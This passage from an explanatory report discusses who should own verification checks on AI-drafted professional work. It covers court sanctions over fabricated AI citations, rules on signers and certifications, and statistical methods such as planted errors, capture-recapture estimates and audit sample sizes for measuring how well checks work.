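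Research on nurses supports the objection more strongly. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip required double checks. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check was unnecessary. The review recommends that hospitals require double checks only in higher-risk situations and provide the staff and working arrangements needed to do them.

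A firm can answer the objection by assigning a check only to someone with the access, knowledge, time and authority to do it. Before the analyst accepts a check, the partner writes down how many minutes it will take and when the analyst will have that time. An analyst who lacks the time or a source can decline, and the partner then owns the check until the partner fixes the problem. If the partner decides to send the report with unchecked rows, the record shows who made that decision.

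This works only if people can decline without harming their careers, and no form can guarantee that. One test is to ask when an owner last held back a report. If nobody has done so in a year, and clients have found errors in that time, owners probably don't have that authority in practice.

Even a well-supported owner will miss some errors, as the catch rates in every experiment show. The firm should hold owners responsible for doing the check as agreed and recording it honestly. If it punishes them for every error they miss, they will have a reason to hide the next one.

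### Giving the checks to junior staff

Checking tends to fall to the most junior person available, whose hours are cheapest. This can be sensible for exact comparisons. In the 2026 trial, early-career nurses working alone caught at least as many errors as experienced ones. A junior who types in each figure from its source may check the figures as well as a partner would, and will have more time to do it.

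Juniors are less suited to checks that depend on knowing the subject. In the Chinese radiology test described earlier, residents caught far fewer of the planted errors than senior radiologists did. Someone new to a market may not see that a cited study covers the wrong customers or that the draft leaves out the main competitor.

Rank can also keep junior staff quiet. The review of double checks notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's preparation. An assistant who finds an error in a paragraph a partner likes needs to be able to report it to someone else.

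A junior who spends two years only matching numbers to tables may not learn enough to own the harder checks later, which would leave the firm with fewer people who can. Macfarlanes expects supervised work with AI to help junior lawyers learn faster, which is plausible if they also research and write. Rotating the work and having juniors write some sections themselves from the sources would help.

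### Handoffs between firms

A check is most likely to end up without an owner when a draft passes between firms. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, each firm assumed that the other had checked the citations. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that Boies Schiller also failed to catch AI errors that its co-counsel at another firm had introduced.

A firm that receives a draft late can be responsible for a check it has no time to do. In Delaware's federal court, three lawyers worked on a brief that cited authorities AI had invented. One was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the state who files for colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three had violated professional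 rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

At ten minutes per citation, a brief with 20 citations takes 200 minutes to check. If it arrives an hour before filing, the receiving firm can only trust the sender, cut the unchecked citations or miss the deadline. The firms should agree on a delivery time that leaves enough time for the check, and on who decides what to do if the draft arrives late.

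The sending firm should pass on its item list with the draft, showing who checked each item, which version they checked, and which text AI wrote. The receiving firm should name one person to go through that list when it arrives. Even if the list is complete, that person should open the sources for the most important items, because a tick from another firm is a primed check.

### Owners for the market report

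For the market report, the firm adds two people to the team of analyst, editor and partner. A research assistant does the exact comparisons. A second analyst, who had no part in the draft, does the checks that need more knowledge of the market.

With page references in the draft, the assistant needs 190 minutes and the second analyst needs 180. The first analyst would otherwise have done most of this work, but 90 minutes are new, because other people now check the calculations and quotations that the first analyst prepared by hand. The total rises from 1,100 to 1,190 minutes, still about half the 2,400 minutes the first analyst would need without AI. The second analyst also needs some time to learn what the client asked.

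When a check's owner and the drafter disagree, the disputed item stays out of the report until a third person decides. For a copied figure, the drafter has to produce the page that supports it. If the partner drafted the passage, another partner takes their place in the last column.

| Item | Owner | Source of record | When | Evidence left | Who decides a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copied figures | Research assistant | Company accounts, statistical tables | Finished draft | Value typed from the source, with page and date | Second analyst |
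| 10 calculated figures | Second analyst | The same, for each input | Finished draft | Separate calculation in a spreadsheet | Partner |
| 25 citations: existence and details | Research assistant | The work itself, from its publisher | When the source list is ready | Saved first page | Second analyst |
| 25 citations: support | Second analyst | The cited passage and the text around it | Finished draft | The passage and a note of what it establishes | Partner |
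| 8 quotations | Research assistant | Recording or published original | Finished draft | Original words, speaker, and time or page | Second analyst |
| 20 other facts | Research assistant | Registers, official notices, contracts | Finished draft | Source entry and date of the check | Second analyst |
| 15 required points: the list | Analyst | Client's questions, regulator's register, research file | Before drafting | Dated list | Partner |
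| 15 required points: whether they appear | Second analyst | The dated list | Finished draft | Page number or "absent" | Partner |
| Text from another firm | Analyst | The sources that firm used | On arrival | Sender's item list, with unchecked items marked | Partner |
| Changes after the checks | Editor | Saved copy of the checked version | After the last edit | Comparison of the two versions | Second analyst |
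| Recommendation | Partner | Client's questions and the checked evidence | Before and after reading the draft | Partner's notes from both readings | Partner, with the analyst's objection on file |

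## What the person who signs answers for

In the plan for the market report, the partner checks only the recommendation but signs for all the checks. That would be ordinary in auditing, where a partner signs an opinion that rests mostly on other people's work. A lawyer who signs an American court filing has much less freedom to rely on someone else's check.

### What Rule 11 requires

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers that lawyers file in US federal civil cases. A lawyer who signs and files one certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe that evidence supports the factual claims and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. Judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done before signing, so a lawyer can break the rule through an honest mistake.

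The rule doesn't set out how to make the inquiry, but in *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on. Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, applied that standard to an online retailer's lawyer who had asked a new law clerk to do the reading for a motion. The clerk assured her that every citation had been confirmed, but the judge found eight places where a case didn't support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or didn't contain the quoted words.

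The lawyer argued that asking for the check and receiving the assurance was a reasonable inquiry. Kearney disagreed, holding that the signer is responsible however the firm divides the work, and ordered her to pay $4,000 of her own money. Her response to an early warning also counted against her. The other side pointed out one false quotation on 18 November 2025, and her staff caught the clerk using AI in two other cases the same day, but a week later she filed a reply without rechecking the motion.

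The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona (2025) considered a brief that a contractor had drafted and a supervising attorney had reviewed. The supervisor called the arguments "great" and noted several weaknesses, none of them related to the citations. The court still applied Rule 11 to the lawyer who signed the brief.

Lawyers have a separate duty to supervise. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require partners and other supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that people working under them follow the professional rules. A partner might meet that duty with clear instructions, training and enough staff, even if a junior once ignored the instructions. The partner would still have to make an inquiry before signing a brief.

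On this strict reading, an assistant's check can shorten the signer's check but can't replace it. If the assistant saves each cited passage beside the sentence it supports, the signer might need four minutes per citation instead of ten. For the 27 citations in *Lacey v. State Farm*, that would be 108 minutes instead of 270. The assistant has to copy the passages from the court or a legal database, and the signer should open a few of the sources there as well.

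### Johnson v. Dunn

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama described a legal team in which each lawyer trusted the next. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. Dunn's law firm, Butler Snow, filed two motions in May 2025 that together contained five false citations.

William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm, drafted the first motion, which asked for permission to question Johnson under oath. He sent it to his supervisors, the partners Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. On 7 May, Reeves returned it with four citations he had taken from ChatGPT and hadn't checked. Cranford read the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motion that day. Lunsford did not review it.

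The second motion, which asked the court to make Johnson hand over evidence, went much the same way. Cranford sent the draft on Saturday 10 May, and Reeves replied at about 2:45 on Sunday morning with another citation from ChatGPT. Cranford told the court that Reeves had marked his changes in the first motion but not in this one. Lunsford looked over the new version on Sunday evening and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes. He had concentrated on the facts and headings because Reeves had already reviewed the draft. Cranford filed the motion on Monday.

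Three days later, Johnson's lawyers told the court that the citations appeared to be invented. The judge, Anna Manasco, searched for them without success and ordered Dunn's lawyers to explain. About three hours after her order, Lunsford asked to be excused from the hearing. He later admitted that by then he had done nothing to find out what was wrong with the citations.

| Who | Part in the motions | Outcome |
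|---|---|---|
| Reeves, partner | Added the ChatGPT citations | Reprimanded, removed from the case, referred to the state bar |
| Cranford, main drafter | Signed and filed both motions without checking the additions | The same |
| Lunsford, partner and head of the group | Allowed his name on both, skimmed one | The same |
| Chism, associate | Received copies of drafts, name on the first motion | Released |
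| Potter, attorney | Name on the second motion by mistake | Released |
| Butler Snow | Had a policy that required permission and full checks | Released |

A name at the end of a motion was therefore not enough for a penalty. Daniel Chism had not worked on the motions, supervised nobody, and had not, as far as the judge could tell, let anyone use his signature. Lynette Potter learned of the motions only after the judge's first order. Lunsford, by contrast, led the group and had let Cranford use his name.

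Cranford said he didn't normally check citations that his supervisors added. Lunsford said the group expected whoever added an authority to make sure it was accurate. Manasco faulted Lunsford for neither checking the motions nor asking anyone else to do so. That leaves some doubt about whether asking would have been enough for a supervisor who did not file the motion himself, though it was not enough for the lawyer who signed in *Lifetime Well*.

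The firm was released partly because Rule 11 does not apply to motions about discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence. Manasco had to use the court's inherent power instead, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and she found that the three lawyers' indifference to the truth was serious enough. Rule 11 makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, but under the inherent power Manasco considered only the firm's own conduct, which she found reasonable. Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers about AI in June 2023, and its policy required written permission and full checks. The firm would have had a much harder argument if the false citations had been in a motion to dismiss the case.

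The policy hadn't stopped anyone from filing unchecked citations. Butler Snow's general counsel told the court that the firm had no specific policy on whose names went on a filing, and that it needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it to them. The firm promised a new procedure for confirming every authority before filing.

The group's habits had probably seemed safe. After the hearing, 28 lawyers from another firm, Morgan Lewis, checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from Alabama cases involving the same lawyers since April 2023 and found no other fabrications. Trusting the person who added a citation works fairly well as long as that person has read the case, but it gave no protection once Reeves began adding cases he hadn't read.

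Butler Snow also pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty. She reasoned that a lighter penalty would tempt lawyers who were already confident about the law to skip the check.

### Local counsel who sign other lawyers' work

A lawyer from another state can usually appear in a federal court for one case if local counsel join it. Local counsel often receive a finished brief shortly before the deadline. Four recent decisions treated them quite differently:

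| Court | Other lawyers | Local counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, January 2026 | $4,000 fine | No fine, but had to send the opinion to a local lawyers' association |
| Oregon, March 2026 | 85 percent of $94,704 in legal fees | 15 percent, or $14,206 |
| Mississippi, June 2026 | Fines of $2,500 and $3,500, and a two-year bar from the court | $1,000 fine for each of two lawyers, and removal from the case |
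| Delaware, November 2026 | $3,000 sanction for each of two lawyers | In breach, but no sanction |

The Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, was a family dispute over a winery. The plaintiffs' three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). In December 2025, Judge Mark Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", as ABA Journal reports. He struck the briefs and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The penalties eventually totaled $110,204, including a $15,500 fine, although Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) described the case as still ongoing in October.

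The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) reprints much of Clarke's later ruling on the local lawyer. The lawyer said he had taken no part in the briefs and had not known that the rules required him to review his colleague's filings. Clarke wrote that local counsel must take a meaningful part in the case, though they do not ordinarily have to confirm the other lawyer's citations. This lawyer had reviewed none of his colleague's work, although an earlier order had required him to help ensure compliance with the court's rules. He also had "serious concerns" about his client and his colleague, yet planned to stay in the case until the briefing was over.

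Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi took a stricter view in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. Lawyers on both sides of a fee dispute had cited invented cases in their filings. One local lawyer had discussed the substance of drafts with her colleague but hadn't checked the citations. The other had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read, and she did so again with these, which he hadn't received. Aycock held that the duty to verify is absolute and that a lawyer can't pass it to co-counsel.

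Part of the difference comes from what the lawyers signed. Clarke relied on a local rule and on the application in which the Oregon lawyer had vouched for his colleague. Aycock applied Rule 11, because the local lawyers had signed the false briefs. This doesn't explain why the Mississippi lawyers fared worse than the one in Pennsylvania, who had also signed a brief without checking it. All three admitted their mistake. One of the Mississippi lawyers had also gone through every filing her side had made in that court and reported herself to the state bar, but Aycock still fined her and removed her from the case.

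Local counsel in the Delaware case that Law360 reports may have benefited from the brief's late arrival and from accepting responsibility. But lateness is an unreliable defense. In *Lifetime Well*, the lead lawyer complained that she had only three business days to write the motion, and Kearney answered that she and her client had known about the dispute for longer. A lawyer who signs an unchecked brief can expect a judge to find a violation, but the penalty depends a good deal on the judge.

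The signer can even pay more than the person who used AI. In *N.Z. v. Fenix*, a California case that Kearney cites, the drafter had to pay $3,000 and the co-counsel who signed had to pay $10,000. The signing firm had skipped its usual check of other firms' text because it had a long relationship with the drafter.

Judges also disagree about whether to sanction the organization. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the two law firms paid and no individual did. In the Delaware *Leiske* case, only the lawyer paid. Brinsa reports that his firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* describes another Oregon case, in which the judge imposed no formal sanctions after one lawyer took responsibility and the firm promised to educate its staff. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used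 Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026) reports that a judge in North Carolina ordered leaders of a federal prosecutor's office to explain why the whole office shouldn't share responsibility for one prosecutor's invented quotations.

There is a good case for making firms pay, since they decide how much time lawyers have for checking. But if a firm has to pay no matter what precautions it took, it gets no credit for taking them. A judge could ask whether the firm had named someone to check the brief and given that person enough time. A general warning about AI, like the one Butler Snow had issued two years earlier, is much weaker evidence of care.

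The Pennsylvania local lawyer now requires his colleague's firm to send him every filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, with a list of the authorities and a copy of each one. This is more useful than another warning because it gives him time to check them. He should also refuse any request to use his signature in advance.

### Certificates and declarations

Some courts require lawyers to state in the filing whether they used AI. The federal court for northern Texas requires disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. In Pennsylvania, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga's order of May 2025 goes further, requiring anyone who uses generative AI for a filing to identify the tool and the text it produced, and to certify that they have verified every citation. *Judges AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*, on the law firm Crowell & Moring's website,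 reports similar certification requirements from a federal judge in Colorado.

These rules can miss the people most likely to sign unchecked work. Cranford and Lunsford did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, and neither of the local lawyers in Mississippi knew that their colleagues had used AI. If a form had asked them about AI, they could honestly have answered no. To prevent this, whoever adds AI text would have to tell everyone else, which Reeves and the first firm in *Lacey* failed to do.

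Florida requires signers to verify that authorities exist and are accurately cited, even if they believed a person wrote the draft. In New South Wales, the author of written submissions prepared with AI must verify that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant to the proceedings. But a relevant case may not support the claim it is cited for, so a firm writing its own certificate should explicitly require signers to check that each authority does.

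The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, considered these options in its interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. It proposed that lawyers' statements of case and written arguments should need no AI declaration, as long as the document names the lawyer taking professional responsibility. The Council expected AI to become so common in legal software that lawyers would struggle to say when they had used it. It also worried that declarations would lead to more questions and delays, and that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility away from the lawyer.

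Witness statements for trial are different because they should be in the witness's own words. The interim report proposed that lawyers declare they hadn't used AI to generate the content, including by strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the evidence. Transcription would still be allowed. This distinction also makes sense for checking, because a lawyer can compare a citation with a judgment, but once a model has turned "I think he was there" into "he was there", the lawyer needs the recording or the witness to detect the change.

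The Council has since issued its final recommendations. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reported on 30 October that the Council wants people to declare using AI to prepare witness statements and expert reports. As reported, this seems less strict than the interim proposal, under which a lawyer who had used AI to rephrase a witness's evidence couldn't have signed the declaration. Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) says the recommendations also touch on people who represent themselves. The interim report had left them out.

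Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* indicates that the Council wants to put this into effect through a new practice direction. A practice direction supplements the court rules, so the recommendations don't bind anyone until the authorities adopt one. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers find the boundary unclear and worry that routine preparation and research could count as AI "influencing" the evidence. A clearer rule would list particular acts, as the interim report did with rephrasing and transcription.

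### Journalism, medicine and audit

The European Union's AI Act treats published text much as the English proposal would treat lawyers' documents. Under Article 50(4), an organization that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The organization is exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the timetable in the 2024 Act, this duty applies from 2 August 2026.

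Article 50(4) doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. An editor may meet the requirement by reading an article for sense without opening a source, so the exemption doesn't assure readers that anyone checked the quotations. It also doesn't affect whether the publisher is liable for a false statement. The market report is a private document for one client and would normally fall outside the provision, but the firm would have to consider the provision before posting the report on its website.

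Journalism has no general equivalent of Rule 11. A byline shows who gets credit for an article, but not who checked what, so news organizations depend on their own standards. The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material, which means a reporter has to confirm it before using it. This is a stronger safeguard than a label if an editor asks how the reporter confirmed it.

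A doctor's signature on a clinic note resembles a witness's. Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, treats the signature as confirming that the note adequately documents the care, even if a scribe wrote it. An assistant could check the note against a recording and correct the dose, but the doctor would still be affirming what happened. Signing soon after the visit helps, because a doctor who signs 26 notes in the evening may remember little about the ninth. A line such as "dictated but not read" warns the next doctor that nobody checked the note, but it doesn't make the note more accurate.

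Auditors have the most developed rules for relying on other people's checks. An audit opinion gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, not that every figure is right. In the United States, the partner in charge may use assistants but is responsible for the audit and must make sure they are properly supervised. The audit file must show who did and who reviewed each piece of work, and when.

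An American auditor can sometimes divide responsibility with another firm. If that firm audited a subsidiary, the lead auditor may refer to it in the published report and disclose how much of the business the firm covered. But K&L Gates could not have protected itself in *Lacey* by noting that Ellis George had supplied some of the citations.

Good records don't establish that a tool works. An audit file can show that a partner reviewed an AI tool's output, but not how many errors the tool or the partner missed. In June 2025, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported that the largest firms were not formally monitoring how automated tools affected audit quality.

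### Whether sanctions and certificates reduce errors

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Manasco argued that fines and embarrassment can't be effective deterrents, because there are so many cases. One lawyer in the Mississippi case apologized at a hearing on 20 January 2026, then in March filed two documents in a Louisiana court that contained nonexistent cases and statutes. This gives Manasco's argument only limited support, because neither court had sanctioned the lawyer by then. It shows only that a hearing and an apology were not enough. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that in another case, a lawyer with nearly 40 years' experience asked for a penalty of just $950, citing the more than $73,000 in sanctions he had already paid.

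Cases like these can't show how many lawyers started checking after reading about someone else's fine. The total could also rise even while sanctions worked if many more lawyers began using AI. The recent fall in Charlotin's quarterly counts may be due more to better models than to sanctions. Threatening a lawyer's license also doesn't affect people who represent themselves.

Small fines probably won't deter a lawyer who considers only money from skipping citation checks. Suppose skipping the check on 20 citations saves 200 minutes, worth $1,000 at $300 an hour. If one unchecked brief in ten leads to a $3,000 fine, the average fine per unchecked brief is $300, and the lawyer still comes out ahead. The fine would have to exceed $10,000 to change that. Few lawyers decide so coldly, and losing a client or a place on the case could cost far more than the fine.

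Manasco chose removal from the case for this reason, but removing lawyers can also hurt their clients. In Mississippi, Aycock, who had already canceled the trial, removed every lawyer on both sides and gave the parties 60 days to find new ones. Penalties that address the cause, such as requiring a firm to pay for an independent check of its next 20 filings, seem preferable where possible. No court in these cases tried that, although Butler Snow paid for a similar check of its past filings.

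The main criticism of certificates is that they duplicate existing duties. A lawyer who ignores Rule 11 can ignore a certificate too, and signing one more form may become automatic. That criticism is persuasive when the certificate only repeats a general promise of accuracy.

But Rule 11 doesn't cover discovery motions, so Manasco had to find something equivalent to bad faith before she could penalize the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*. A court order that applied to every filing would fill that gap. A specific certificate also leaves less room for misunderstanding. Cranford could sign a motion while assuming that Reeves had checked the citations, but he would have had more trouble signing a statement that he had opened each case himself. Such a certificate would plausibly prompt some lawyers to do the check, but neither the courts nor the Council offers data on whether it does.

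For the market report, the firm can write the partner's sign-off to match what people did. It should identify the final version, name the owner of each group of checks, and list any rows that are still open. The partner should also record which sources they opened personally. If the research assistant checked the 30 copied figures and the partner reopened the five that matter most to the recommendation, the sign-off should give both numbers.

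## Measuring whether the checks work, and when one can be sampled or dropped

Even an accurate sign-off that the research assistant checked all 30 copied figures in the market report doesn't show how many wrong figures the assistant would have noticed. To find out, the firm has to test the assistant on errors it already knows about, or estimate from other evidence how many errors the assistant missed.

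### Planting errors

The firm takes old drafts it has already corrected, changes 20 items and keeps a list of the changes. The assistant then checks the drafts in the usual way. If the assistant finds 14 of the 20 changes, the measured catch rate is 70 percent.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If an assistant finds 14 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably consistent with that result, runs from about 46 to 88 percent. An assistant who then finds 16 of 20 the next month hasn't necessarily improved. With 80 planted errors and 56 found, the interval narrows to between 59 and 80 percent. The firm also needs a separate rate for each kind of item, because 14 out of 20 could mean the assistant caught all ten wrong names but only four of ten omissions.

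*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, and its design is worth copying. For each paper, the researchers made one clean copy and three copies with about four errors each, spread across general claims, mathematics, numbers and citations. Each kind of error appeared once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. The clean copies showed how often the systems raised false alarms.

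Spreading the errors over three copies kept them fairly sparse, as they probably are in a real paper. An office should plant them even more sparsely, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A draft with 20 planted errors will probably make the check look better than it is. Planting one or two errors in each of a dozen live drafts would be more realistic, but somebody would have to remove them before delivery.

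Airports also use their planted weapon images to measure screeners' performance. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training. But such tests may not be the best way to catch more real targets. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test cases did not raise the catch rate above that of double screening.

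Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compares planted bugs with real ones in the same hardware designs. Twelve AI models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so a test using only planted bugs would have shown about a third of the real miss rate. One likely reason is that a planted bug changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right. Similarly, a market size with two digits swapped may be easier to notice than a figure from the wrong column that fits the argument.

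The gap was much wider in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). Its AI review system caught more than 70 percent of planted contradictions involving a paper's main claim. For papers that authors had withdrawn because of real errors, it raised the same problem or a similar one in only 26 percent. Part of the difference comes from the subjects, since the planted errors were in AI papers and most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. Some planted errors were also conspicuous. Human raters found that 34 percent of a sample of 50 didn't fit the neighboring sentences.

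A firm can make its tests more realistic by saving the faulty version whenever a check, an audit or a client finds a defect, and using it in later tests. *VADE* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 133 defects in finance and law analyses. A second worker had found them by deriving each answer from the evidence without seeing the first analysis. The researchers gave the faulty analyses and the evidence to an inspector, who found 57 percent of the defects and missed 32 percent entirely. For 29 of the 42 missed defects, the repair had changed the main conclusion.

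This result favors reworking an important calculation from its sources over reading somebody else's version. But the comparison is biased toward reworking, because it includes only defects that reworking had already found. Any collection of real defects has the same limitation, since a firm can save only the ones that somebody noticed. The firm should therefore also plant some omissions, which were the only errors that every system in Litvak's test missed.

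### Estimating what two readers missed

A firm can also estimate how many defects remain in a real draft by having two people check it separately. Suppose the research assistant finds 12 defects, the second analyst finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Together they have found 14 different defects.

*Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya, 1976) shows how to estimate the number of defects both readers missed. The analyst found 8 of the 12 defects the assistant found, or two-thirds. If the analyst found two-thirds of all defects, then the total is 15, because the analyst found 10. The two readers found 14 between them, so one remains. In general, if the readers find *a* and *b* defects, with *c* in common, the total is about *ab*/*c*. The number both missed is about (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c* (Weisstein, *Proofreading Mistakes*), which here is 4 × 2/8 = 1.

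The formula divides by zero if the two lists have nothing in common. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends Chapman's version, (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1, which avoids this problem and gives 14.9 in this example.

Both formulas assume that the second reader is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the first reader found it. In practice, a misspelled company name is easy for both readers to see, and a missing competitor is hard for both. The easy defects fill both lists, and the large overlap makes the estimate too low.

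El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated this with a document containing 30 defects, 20 of them hard to see. Each of two able readers had a 72 percent chance of finding an easy defect and an 8 percent chance of finding a hard one. Together they would find about 12 on average. The typical estimate from Chapman's formula was 14 defects in total, which implied that two were still undiscovered, when there were about 18. When all 30 defects were easy to see, the typical estimate was correct.

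Data from real software inspections show the same weakness. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that a model can be extremely misleading if it gives every misprint the same chance of detection.

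The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that it is a minimum whenever readers tend to find the same items. An estimate of six remaining defects is a good reason to check the draft again, but an estimate of one is only a weak reason to stop. The method is still useful, since El-Emam and Laitenberger found that Chapman's version led to better decisions about repeating an inspection than a policy of never repeating one. If the readers specialize, one in figures and the other in law, the estimate can instead be too high, because they will find few of the same defects even if few remain.

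Two AI reviewers are especially likely to share blind spots. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by the same model shared 52.2 percent of their combined findings, compared with 37 to 46 percent for reviews by different models. The larger overlap would lower the estimate of how many errors remain, even if it arose only because the model repeated its own mistakes.

### Auditing delivered work

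The number of corrections is a poor measure of a check. If an analyst corrected 30 defects in April and 15 in May, the model may have improved or the analyst may have hurried. The firm instead has to count the defects that the check missed. Lijo recommends a blind audit of finished work, in which an independent auditor looks for anything the person who commissioned the work would send back.

Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft, which contains two wrong figures. One compares it with the company filings, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks more efficient on a timesheet and has no corrections to report, but an audit would find both errors in that analyst's version.

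The firm should choose reports for audit at random, including those that nobody complained about. If an auditor examines 50 delivered reports and finds a defect in two, the measured escape rate is 4 percent, with a confidence interval from about 0.5 to 14 percent. The auditor will also miss some defects. If earlier tests suggest that the auditor notices 70 percent of faulty reports, a better estimate is 5.7 percent. When two auditors read the same reports, recording who found what is useful because *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) indicates that the overlap makes the estimate more precise.

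Audits can also show whether a particular check is worth the time it takes. Suppose reports take 18 minutes less without the check, but three more in every hundred go out with a defect. Skipping the check then saves time only if an escaped defect takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03) to deal with. Lijo uses this calculation for whole AI tools, but it works equally well for one check.

When an AI reviewer chooses which items a person sees, the audit has to include some items it did not choose. In Chang and Zhang's hypothetical example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers for human experts, who judge 120 of them good enough to accept. The experts then know that 60 percent of the selections were right, but not how many good papers are among the other 800. If the AI reviewers tend to select the same papers, the overlap between their selections implies at least 150. For a reliable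 figure, the experts have to read a random sample of the 800. A sample of 192 would estimate the number of good papers missed to within 50, or 5 percent of the whole collection, with 95 percent confidence.

For the market report, this means opening the sources for some figures that every AI reviewer passed, since the reviewers may share a mistake.

### What a record of checks should contain

An audit is much easier if the checkers have left a record that somebody else can follow. A tick next to "page 4" gives a later reader nothing to repeat. A useful row identifies the item, the source, the value, the person and the version:

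| Field | Weak entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Page 4 | Market size, 2025, page 4, second paragraph |
| Source opened | Statistical office | Market table, March edition, "Total" row, 2025 column |
| Value found | OK | 2,413 million dollars |
| Person and date | Research team | The assistant's name, 14 May |
| Version | Final | Draft 6, with a saved copy |
| Result | ✓ | Draft 6 has 4.2 billion: defect, corrected in draft 7 |

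A careless checker could copy the value from the draft without opening the table. To make this harder, the record should include a detail that appears only in the source, such as the unrounded figure or the previous year's value. Draft 6 doesn't contain 2,413, so the assistant must have found it somewhere else. The partner can then choose five rows at random and repeat the checks.

The record must also include the rows where nothing was wrong, because the firm can't calculate an error rate from defects alone. It should show which rows are still unchecked, which flags were false alarms, and whether the checker chose an item at random or because it looked risky. If the firm may later drop the check, the record also needs the model version, the instructions and the type of source for each draft.

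### How many clean drafts it takes to drop a check

Suppose the firm wants to stop checking one kind of short draft. In the earlier example, checking no longer saved time once fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts had a defect (the break-even error rate). The firm audits *k* drafts and finds no defects. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *q*)^*k*. At 95 percent confidence, the firm can rule out any error rate that would make this chance less than 5 percent. The highest rate it can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or about 3/*k*.

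| Clean drafts in a row | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 352 | 0.85% |
| 1,766 | 0.17% |

Lijo therefore requires 352 audited drafts with no defects before the check can be dropped. Even a good model will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.4 percent, less than half the limit, the chance of at least one defect in 352 drafts is about 76 percent. After one defect, the firm needs about 560 drafts in total to support the same conclusion. It should set the number of drafts in advance, because a firm that starts again after every defect will eventually pass by luck.

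The rule also assumes that the auditor finds every defect. If the auditor notices only 70 percent of faulty drafts, the firm needs about 500 clean drafts.

A firm that writes one market report a week would need nearly seven years to collect 352 reports, but it can collect evidence about single items faster. The three-minute check of a copied figure saves time if more than about 0.5 percent of figures are wrong, and finding no errors in 588 figures, or about 20 reports, would show that the rate is lower. But figures from the same table aren't independent. If 12 of them come from an outdated edition, all 12 may be wrong, so it is safer to count them as one observation.

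The result holds only while the kind of task, model version and sources stay the same, because the calculation treats past and future drafts as random draws from one pool. As with Deming's rule, a change in any of these can make the old results useless. Fox and colleagues had the same problem when they moved their AI reviewers from the benchmark to notes from commercial scribes.

### Releasing only some answers without review

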